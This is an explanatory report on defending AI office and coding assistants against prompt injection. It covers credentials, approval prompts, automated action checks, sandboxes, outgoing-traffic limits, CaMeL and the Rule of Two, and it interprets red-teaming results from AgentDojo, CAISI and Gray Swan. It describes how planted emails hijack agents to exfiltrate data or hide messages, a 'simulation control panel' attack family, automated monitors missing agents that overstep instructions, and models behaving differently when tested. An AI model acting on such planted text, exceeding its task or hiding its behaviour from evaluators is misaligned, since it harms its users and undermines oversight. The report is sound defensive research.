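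Least privilege requires someone to work out in advance what access each task needs. Short-lived credentials need a system to issue new ones, and they may expire during a long agent session.

A flaw in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, shows that temporary credentials still need narrow permissions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, the firm BeyondTrust found that an attacker could use a specially written package name to run commands inside the service's sandbox and read the temporary credentials there. The attacker could then do whatever those credentials allowed. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no credentials when the code needs none. Amazon needed a second fix because its first was incomplete.

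Permissions also can't show whether the user wanted a particular action. An assistant with permission to send mail for the finance manager can use it to send an email the manager didn't want sent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

### Human approval

Asking the user to approve each action could catch actions that are permitted but unwanted. In practice, people approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97 percent. By themselves, these rates are weak evidence that users miss unwanted actions, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

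In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and at some point in each session an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

The testers weren't risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than developers are at work. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product decision. But even if real developers rejected three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

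Independent research also suggests that approval often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear, with some reports falling into both groups. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that someone who keeps clicking "approve" may be acting from habit or fatigue rather than increased trust in the agent.

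Approval prompts could be more informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. A developer may recognise `python3 setup.py` as a routine way to install something, but the command runs whatever code is in that file.

Even an accurate approval prompt can mislead the user. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, describes a flaw in Cursor that let planted text change environment variables without the developer seeing it. If the developer later approved a harmless command such as `git branch`, the attacker's code ran instead. The developer made no mistake, so paying closer attention would not have stopped the attack. Cursor has fixed the flaw.

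Asking users fewer and better questions may help. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of single actions. Some probably just wanted a different design, but they were evidently reading the plans. The remaining questions may still miss something. In a simulation for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attack that split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time when the policy didn't limit the total, and never when it did.

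Anthropic has replaced most of these prompts with an automated check called auto mode. A second model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they happen. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so instructions planted in them can't reach it directly. This check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The human testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

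The check did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17 percent, while blocking only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems, which is good advice provided reviewers get few enough requests to read each one.

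### Sandboxes and the Docker flaw

A sandbox limits the damage from an action that a user or an automated check should have refused. But Anthropic says that someone has to configure each new capability, and that anything that needs the network or the user's own machine breaks the isolation.

Most useful agents need at least one key, for example to call a model or push code. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, was designed to let an agent use a key without holding it, so that even an agent that fully obeyed an attacker could not hand over the key. The developer stores the key on her own computer, outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request with a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key if the request is going to an approved destination (Faisal, 2026, *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal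 Developers' API Keys*).

Developers can also add kits, packages that set up a particular agent. Docker says that approving a kit's use of a key records the domains that may receive it. Endor Labs, a security firm, disclosed in *CVE-2026-136998* that this record did not protect the key.

The program did not check the destination again on later runs, according to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026). Suppose a developer approved a kit that sent her Anthropic key only to Anthropic. If an attacker later took over the kit and released an update that named his own server as the destination, Docker's program would insert the real key and send it to him without asking her again.

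The sandbox worked, in that the agent never escaped from its virtual machine or read the key. The theft happened in the trusted program outside the sandbox, which had the key and followed a weak rule about where to send it. Plugin4Shell was similar in that someone approved one version of an add-on and the software then accepted another.

PCQuest reports that the flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, from version 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026 in version 0.55.0, which enforces the approved destinations. Endor Labs rated the flaw 8.2 on the CVSS scale. Its researcher Peyton Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test key, and there is no confirmed case of widespread use by attackers. An attacker needed control of a kit that the developer had already approved, which makes the attack harder than sending an email.

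A narrowly scoped key would have reduced the harm here too.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

A company can also allow its assistant to contact only approved destinations. This worked better than any other defence in the Silent Egress experiment, where the agent tried to send out the secret in every run and never succeeded. However, the agent can't look up documentation on an unfamiliar site or research a new supplier until someone extends the list.

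Attackers can get around the approved list if a service on it will forward requests to any address. They have taken data from Microsoft's Copilot this way more than once.

The list also has to cover every type of traffic. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), published in June, describes another flaw in Docker Sandboxes. The product checked web requests against its list but not DNS lookups, which turn a site's name into a numerical address. A lookup eventually reaches a server run by the name's owner, so a program can send data out by hiding it in the name it looks up. The entry rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.7.

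### Logging

After an attack, a company can use its logs to find out which keys to cancel and what data it lost. Logging doesn't stop attacks, but it hardly affects what the assistant can do for its user. The logs may contain confidential text, so the company has to protect them too. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend keeping records at every stage of an agent's work, in a form that reveals tampering.

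Even a complete log can make a security failure look like normal activity. When Docker Sandboxes sent a key to the wrong server, its log recorded a permitted connection but not that the request contained a key. BeyondTrust warned that an attacker's activity in Amazon's AgentCore could look like the application's normal work. Daytona (2026), which provides sandboxes for running code, found a flaw that exposed a credential with all the permissions of the account that launched the sandbox. It said that misuse would have appeared as ordinary activity in its audit logs because the requests would have carried a valid credential.

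Logs may also come too late. Docker Hub's download counter runs five to six minutes behind, and bots had tried most of the decoy keys within that time. Logs would help more if they recorded which text was in the model's context, along with each request's credential and destination. An investigator could then connect an unusual request to the email that caused it.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

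Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), published in 2025, tries to make an assistant safe to use even if one of its models follows a planted instruction. It treats the models as untrusted parts of a larger program and doesn't rely on them to police themselves. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, thought it looked like an important advance.

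Suppose the finance manager asks her assistant to find the closing date in the lawyers' latest email and send it to the board secretary. In CaMeL, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes in detail, two models and an ordinary program share the work:

1. A planning model receives only the manager's request. It writes a short program that fetches the lawyers' latest email, extracts a date and sends the date to the secretary. It has not seen any email at this point, so no email can influence the plan.
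2. The interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan, fetches the email.
3. A second model reads the email and returns the date. This model has no tools. If the email contains an instruction to send the purchase price to a stranger, the model may be fooled, but it can't send anything.
4. The interpreter stores the date with a tag that records where it came from and who may receive it.
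5. Before it sends the message, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. The manager named the secretary herself, so the message can go. If the plan had instead taken the recipient's address from the email, the policy could have blocked the message.

This is close to the remedy Hardy proposed for his confused compiler. In CaMeL, unlike in an ordinary assistant, each tool call comes from a particular line of the plan, and the tags show which data went into the call.

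A planted instruction can still change the date. If a stranger could get the interpreter to fetch an email from him instead of the one from the lawyers, the board might receive the wrong date, even though it would be sent the way the manager chose.

The checks also make assistants less useful, and studies disagree about how much. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks that include attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that usefulness collapsed in a rerun of CaMeL with the policy check on, although the check blocked every attack. With the check off, CaMeL still separated the plan from the data, but 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against one model.

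*AutoDojo* (2026) also tested CaMeL on these tasks, along with a similar defence called DRIFT. Without a defence, one model completed 63 percent of its tasks when not under attack, and one set of attacks on it succeeded about half the time. Under the two defences, completion ranged from 26 to 67 percent across several models, while attacks succeeded at most 6.4 percent of the time. This range suggests that the drop in completed tasks depends heavily on how well a model copes with the restrictions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the drop will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

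Simplified copies of a defence may not give the same protection as the original. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a reduced version of CaMeL's policy on agents that use a shell and found no clear drop in successful attacks. Another control, Progent, also made no clear difference to attacks, and it cut usefulness by 64 to 75 percent on three of four models. The paper limits these conclusions to its own adaptations, not the full systems. Still, the results suggest that a company shouldn't assume a product is safe just because its maker describes it as based on CaMeL.

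CaMeL has more trouble when the user's request lets a document control what the agent does. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policy check off, the planning model wrote a program that carried out whatever the file contained. A request to pay the bill in a document raises the same problem, because whoever can edit the document can change the payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four systems struggled with such cases and argues that this type of defence can't resolve them. The argument is persuasive because the user did give the document that authority. The paper also reports near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness for its own system, RANDORI, but outsiders would need to test it with adaptive attacks before anyone could rely on that result.

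Using several agents together creates another gap. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, an attacker plants an instruction in a database that one agent reads. That agent passes the text to an email agent, whose planning model treats it as a trusted request. To prevent this, CaMeL would need to carry the tags from one agent to the next.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that developers can apply before they build anything. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

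- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also covers changes such as deleting files. An agent that needs all three properties must have a person approve its actions or use some other reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email tells it to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Email-Bot has all three properties, so the attack can work. The developer can remove any one of them:

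- Without A, Email-Bot reads only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends. The spam never reaches the model. But the finance manager would again miss mail from outsiders such as the lawyers.
- Without B, it has no private data to steal. Meta's example is a bot in a test environment. This is safe, but an email assistant that can't read its owner's email isn't much use.
- Without C, it can read everything but can send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The manager keeps her summaries and has to look at some messages before they go out.

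Removing property C is the best choice for most office assistants, but developers can easily overlook a way for data to leave. A Copilot that only summarised mail would have seemed to lack property C, yet EchoLeak got data out through an image in the answer.

An agent may also change its properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first does research on the web without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. The developer must make this switch permanent for that session, because text from the web is still in the agent's context.

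The rule is weakest where it relies on human approval, since people caught few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Checking an email draft is probably easier than judging a shell command, because the manager can see who will receive it and what it contains, but she may stop reading drafts after approving dozens of them.

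Meta also warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or false information in an answer. The rule is less precise than CaMeL, which could let a date go to the board secretary but block the purchase price in the same session. But it needs no new architecture, and a developer can apply it to an existing product in an afternoon.

### Which defence addresses which failure

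The table covers attacks through planted text and add-ons, files shared too widely, and agents that go beyond their task. It leaves out flaws in the code that assistants write, because none of these defences makes that code more secure.

| Defence | Planted instructions | Malicious or altered add-on | Files shared too widely | Agent goes beyond its task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | Stops known and careless attacks | May catch hostile text, but not hostile code | No effect | No effect |
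| Model trained to resist | Makes success less likely | Helps against hostile text, but not hostile code | No effect | Helps only if the training covers this too |
| Least privilege | Limits what the attacker can reach | Limits the damage if the add-on has its own narrow access | Solves it if someone corrects the file permissions | Limits the damage |
| Short-lived credentials | Shorten the time a stolen key works | Shorten the time a stolen key works | No effect | Help only once the credential has expired |
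| Human approval | Works if the person reads and understands the request | Misses code that runs without asking | No effect | Works if the person reads and understands the request |
| Automated action check | Blocks many harmful actions | Misses code that runs outside the agent | No effect | Blocks most cases, but missed 17% in a small test |
| Sandbox | Protects files and systems outside it | Contains code that runs inside it | No effect | Protects files and systems outside it |
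| Limits on outgoing traffic | Stop theft through unapproved destinations | Stop theft if they cover the add-on's traffic | No effect | Stop the agent from publishing to unapproved sites |
| Logging | Helps investigators afterwards | Helps investigators afterwards | Can show who received the file's contents | Helps investigators afterwards |
| CaMeL | Keeps planted text from choosing the actions, but not from supplying false data | Little effect if the add-on's code is hostile | No effect | Limits actions to the plan, which may itself be wrong |
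| Agents Rule of Two | Prevents the worst outcomes if the developer finds every way out | Helps if the developer treats the add-on's text as untrustworthy | No effect | Outside its scope |

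## How are assistants tested for these weaknesses, and what do the results show?

A company can check its assistant's defences through red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's consent. Security specialists usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. This rate depends heavily on the test. VentureBeat reports rates from zero to 79 percent for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, depending on what the agent was doing and how many attempts the attacker had.

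### A test from start to finish

Suppose the finance manager's company wants to know whether a stranger's email could get the merger price out of her mailbox. The testers first list the assets, which are things the assistant can reach that someone might steal or damage, such as the price, any password-reset links in her mail, and the power to send and delete messages. The testers also list the entry points where an outsider can put text before the assistant, such as emails, calendar invitations, shared files and web pages.

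Testers then write the attacker's goal as an event they can check. They can use a server log to confirm that "the purchase price reaches a server outside the company", but "leak confidential data" is too vague to check. A thorough test has several goals, since an attacker might prefer to change the closing date in a summary or delete the lawyers' messages.

Instead of using the manager's real mailbox, the testers set up a test account with invented messages, an invented price and fake secrets, such as a password that appears nowhere else. If that password turns up on the testers' server, it must have come from the test account, and the leak does no harm. The account needs the same permissions, plugins and safeguards as a real employee's, because a leak may depend on any of them.

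The testers next make ordinary requests with no attack, such as summarising the week's merger mail or finding the closing date. They need to measure the assistant's usefulness before judging its safety, because an assistant that refused every request would never leak anything. They then plant malicious instructions at one entry point and repeat the same requests, doing this for each combination of entry point and goal. They run each combination several times because a model can respond differently to identical text.

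Testers score the runs by checking the assistant's tool calls, the sent mail, the files and the log of their own server. They also read the assistant's answers. These rarely revealed the theft in the Silent Egress experiment, but a false closing date would show up only there.

Suppose the assistant completes 46 of 50 requests without an attack and 44 of 50 with one, and leaks the price in 3 of the attacked runs. A stricter filter reduces the leaks to 1, but the assistant now completes only 30 requests. The company can judge whether this is an improvement only if it measured both leaks and completed requests, and the answer depends on how much harm a leak would do.

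Testers also have to decide whether an attack that ruins the user's task counts as a success. In the human competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, an attack succeeded only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, a stricter standard than the team used for its automated attacks. That standard suits thefts that have to go unnoticed, but it would miss an attack meant only to stop the manager from getting her summary.

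### AgentDojo

Many researchers use a ready-made version of this procedure called *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated workplaces with invented data, which an agent can read and change using tools. Each workplace has user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals. In the banking workplace, for example, one user task is to pay a bill stored in a file, and one injection task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

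The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, which are attackers' goals. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace, producing 629 security tests.

| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
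| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The simulated data contains placeholders where an outsider could plausibly put text, such as the body of an email, and the benchmark fills them with the attack. The benchmark also lists the tool calls needed to solve each user task, so researchers can place the attack where the agent will read it.

A short program then compares the simulated data before and after the run. If the attacker's goal was to send money, the program checks whether the money moved. Some other benchmarks have a language model judge the results, but Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attack good enough to fool the agent might also fool the judge.

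AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of security tests in which the agent solves the user's task without any harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those tests in which the attacker achieves their goal.

In 2024, the models solved less than 66 percent of the user tasks when there was no attack. Attacks succeeded in less than 25 percent of cases against the best agents, and in 8 percent when a detector screened the incoming text. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model is incompetent rather than secure. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated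 Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). It also checks whether an agent can do the injection task when the user openly requests it, which helps distinguish incompetence from security.

AgentDojo was designed as a framework to which others would add stronger attacks. Tests that use only its built-in attacks measure how a model handles text that its developer has had years to study.

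### What happened when the US government wrote new attacks

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a January 2025 experiment on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had done well on AgentDojo. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace suite, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the strongest existing one.

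The model was the same in both measurements, so the 11 percent result mostly reflected its resistance to known attacks. The new attacks, which the testers had written for only one workplace, also worked in the other three.

CAISI then looked at five attacker goals separately. The success rate averaged 57 percent across goals as different as sending a stranger a harmless email and running a malicious program. It was easy to get the agent to run the program, and doing so was very damaging. A more elaborate goal was to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. This succeeded less often, but a company would care about it far more than about the harmless email. The average doesn't show these differences, so a useful test report gives the rate for each goal.

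When the testers tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average rose from 57 to 80 percent.

The model is long out of date, and its rates can't be applied to current assistants. But the jump from 11 to 81 percent is still a good reason to ask who wrote the attacks whenever a vendor publishes a low figure.

### Public competitions

A few government testers can try only a limited number of attacks, so competitions recruit hundreds of people to attack the same models for prizes. The company Gray Swan ran two large competitions in 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers.

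*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the spring competition, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. They got every model to break its rules in every kind of scenario. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 percent of attempts and direct attacks in 5.7 percent. When the organisers later replayed the best attacks, one attempt per scenario succeeded in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts succeeded in nearly all scenarios on most models.

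The competition later that year covered only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which an agent used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attack succeeds if a planted marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

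In most scenarios, a participant had to get the agent to carry out a harmful action and hide the attack from the user. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the action, and a language model then scored whether the agent's visible answer hid the attack.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents using business tools were the most vulnerable, with a success rate of 4.8 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for coding agents.

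These rates are much lower than the 27.1 percent from the spring, but they don't show that models improved that much. The scenarios and most of the models were different, and participants in the later competition also had to hide the attack.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, while a real attacker usually knows much less. But the rates also include every experiment along the way, even attempts that participants never submitted for judging, which makes them lower. The 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5 is therefore closer to how often people found a working attack than to how often a known attack succeeds. When the researchers replayed successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so an attacker who has found one effective email can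 send it to many people.

Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 percent). For a company whose assistant does one job, whether that job is among the 13 matters more than the average success rate across all attempts.

The replays also showed that attacks transfer mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the benchmark that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had broken the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A test with attacks collected from weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost perfect. This could easily mislead a company that uses free test material, because Gray Swan publicly released only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen and failed on every closed commercial model. The firm had a good reason to withhold the rest, since criminals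 could have used them, and it offers tests with the full set on request.

One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Small wording changes were enough to adapt the attack to a new task, so an attacker would not have to write a new one from scratch for each company.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers train new models to resist the attacks in every published test, and repeating the competition helps with this problem. Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks that worked on that developer's models. This makes the models safer, but a better score in the next round may partly reflect practice on similar attacks.

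### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish the results of their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 appeared on 24 July. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect attacks. Attackers succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent of the time with 15 attempts. The table compares the rates within 15 attempts.

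| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, in which its own models did best, but the ranking is probably right for attacks of this kind. An outside firm built the benchmark, and Claude models also did best in the 2025 competition, where participants didn't know which model they were attacking. The size of the gap is less certain because it could change with a different set of attacks.

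The system cards also show that results depend heavily on the agent's job and on the safeguards around the model. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any added safeguards. The same model did much worse when it operated a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6 percent of cases. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 percent.

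VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8, released in May, on 7.03 percent of single attempts in a coding environment without safeguards and 2.09 percent with them. The success rate against the older Opus 4.6 was zero, but the difference may be due to better attacks in the newer test. Attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in a browser 31.5 percent of the time without safeguards.

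That browser test used 129 web environments with ten attempts in each. The card reports both a rate per attempt, which is the share of all attempts that worked, and a rate per scenario, which is the share of environments where at least one attempt worked. If exactly one of the ten attempts worked in every environment, the rate per attempt would be 10 percent and the rate per scenario would be 100 percent. Someone comparing two vendors needs to know which rate each of them used.

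No prompt injection attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a large improvement since May, but whether it justifies the word "solved" depends on how strong the evidence from 129 scenarios is.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

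1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attack attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting past an assistant (*p* = 0.01), an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

The same reasoning shows how little a test with no successful attacks proves. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. Any rate above 3/*n* would therefore produce at least one success more than 95 percent of the time, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 percent upper bound. After 300 attempts without a success, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, which would give an attacker who makes 100 attempts a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

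For the 129 browser scenarios, the bound is 3/129, or 2.3 percent, so the result is consistent with a browser agent that attackers could hijack in one of every 43 such situations. The result is evidence of a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. The next table applies the formula to published results. The first row is from CAISI's test, and the Opus 4.5 rows use figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

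| Test | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Testers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five goals | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
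| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula predicts too many successes in every row, probably mainly because scenarios differ in difficulty. An average of 1 percent could mean that every scenario has a 1 percent chance on each attempt. It could also mean that the attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99, in which case 100 attempts would break no more scenarios than one. Real tests fall between these extremes. Attackers break the easy scenarios early, so further attempts go mostly into the difficult ones.

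Other kinds of dependence between attempts help the attacker. People learn from failed attempts and write better ones, as CAISI's testers did, and a formula that gives every attempt the same chance of success leaves this out. In Gray Swan's indirect competition, successes against several models began to come faster partway through. Dziemian and colleagues think participants may have discovered effective methods at that point and reused them.

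Attempts are also not independent when an attacker sends one email to 1,000 employees, because all the employees use the same model and filter. A 1 percent success rate would mean 10 successes on average, but the filter might stop every copy or let every copy through. A company could therefore see no thefts for a long time and then many on one day.

A company can't tell from a single success rate which of these cases it is in. A test report is more useful if it gives the rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts for each scenario and states whether the attackers could change their methods during testing.

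### What the attack sets leave out

The upper bound of 3/*n* also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Damianakis and Psounis examined how much of the range of possible attacks the common benchmarks cover. They sorted attacks by how the text tries to influence the model and found six classes:

- giving a new instruction or cancelling an old one
- imitating a trusted format, such as a system message
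- disguising the text, for example by encoding or rewording it
- applying social pressure, such as a claim of authority
- inventing a role or situation in which the action seems acceptable
- dictating the form of the answer, for example by forbidding a refusal

The four agent benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences each covered only two to four of the six attack techniques. AgentDojo covered four, but only 8 percent of its 36 attack templates disguised the text. None dictated the form of the answer or invented a situation, even though the most adaptable attack in Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection competition worked by inventing one.

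Damianakis and Psounis also looked at a contest in which people attacked an email assistant with working defences. Disguised text appeared in 69 percent of a sample of those attacks, compared with 5 percent of the attacks in the benchmarks. The contestants evidently tried to hide their attacks from the filter, and a benchmark with hardly any disguised attacks can't show how well a filter would stop them. The comparison doesn't show how often disguise worked, though. Only about 2 percent of submissions in such contests succeeded, and disguised text played a part in just one of 13 real incidents the survey analysed, or two counting known variants.

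### Harm to the company that owns the assistant

Some safety benchmarks test for a different problem. AgentHarm, for example, checks whether an agent will help its user commit crimes against other people. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, argue that such benchmarks neglect harm to the organisation that deploys the agent. They list eight kinds, including leaked credentials, deleted data and unauthorised actions. Another kind is the leak of commercially sensitive information such as client lists or merger talks, which would include the finance manager's merger price. None of the four frameworks they compared covers this kind.

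Zhang and Jiang support the argument with a test of their safety system, which stopped every harmful action in AgentHarm but only 4 of AgentDojo's 27 injection tasks. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an ordinary language model with no special preparation recognised 63 percent of the harmful cases in AgentHarm and 59 percent in AgentDojo, so harm to the owner didn't appear harder to detect. Zhang and Jiang conclude that their system's rules were too closely fitted to AgentHarm's commands. The comparison with the ordinary model is also imperfect, because on AgentDojo that model received a description of the attacker's goal instead of the agent's action, which probably made the harm easier to recognise.

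AgentDojo is one of the most widely used benchmarks in the field, and most of its injection tasks harm the user or the user's employer, so the complaint about neglect is also too broad. But a good score on a test like AgentHarm is not a sign that a company's own data is safe.

Zhang and Jiang point out that the same action can be harmless or disastrous depending on who is involved. For example, the manager's job includes emailing the closing date to the board secretary, but sending it to a competitor would be a leak. They recommend that a test specify what belongs to the owner, who may receive it and which actions the owner has approved. Anyone building a general benchmark has to invent these details, but a company testing its own assistant already knows them.

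### A model is not the product

Most of these results come from testing a model with simulated tools, whereas employees use a product with filters, permissions, a browser and connections to other services. According to Damianakis and Psounis, for example, the EchoLeak email combined an instruction with a false compliance reason, and AgentDojo covers both classes. But the data leaked because a Teams service would fetch any address, and AgentDojo has no such service. A model test would also have missed the preview-pane flaws in coding tools, which did not depend on an error by the model.

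The product can also be safer than the model. A token limited to one repository, or a list of approved destinations, can make a hijacked model harmless, but a benchmark of the model alone does not measure these protections. Gray Swan has started a contest to attack complete agents as companies run them, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* calls the most realistic so far. Reflection, which wrote the report, is one of the contest's sponsors, but attacking real products does address a weakness of the earlier contests.

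Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, a problem that Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* calls evaluation awareness.

A company has to repeat its tests because vendors change their products, as the failure of Copilot's confidentiality rule showed. Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.1 since it tested Opus 5, and an assistant that switches to a newer model may not keep the old model's score. Each round of tests should ideally include some attacks devised since the last one.

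## Why is testing before deployment argued for, and who should do it?

Pre-deployment testing can happen before a vendor releases an assistant or before an organisation switches it on for its staff. Even if the product has been on sale for years, the organisation will connect it to files and systems the vendor has never seen.

### The argument for testing first

People who call for this testing usually rely on some or all of these premises:

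1. An assistant acts with its user's authority.
2. Its weaknesses often come from the combination of a model, data and tools, so checking each part separately can miss them.
3. Nobody can recall stolen data.
4. A shared service exposes many customers to the same flaw at once.
5. Similar flaws have returned after vendors repaired earlier ones.

If all this is true, someone should attack the whole product, with the access it will have in use, before anyone relies on it.

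There is little dispute that office assistants and coding agents act with their users' authority.

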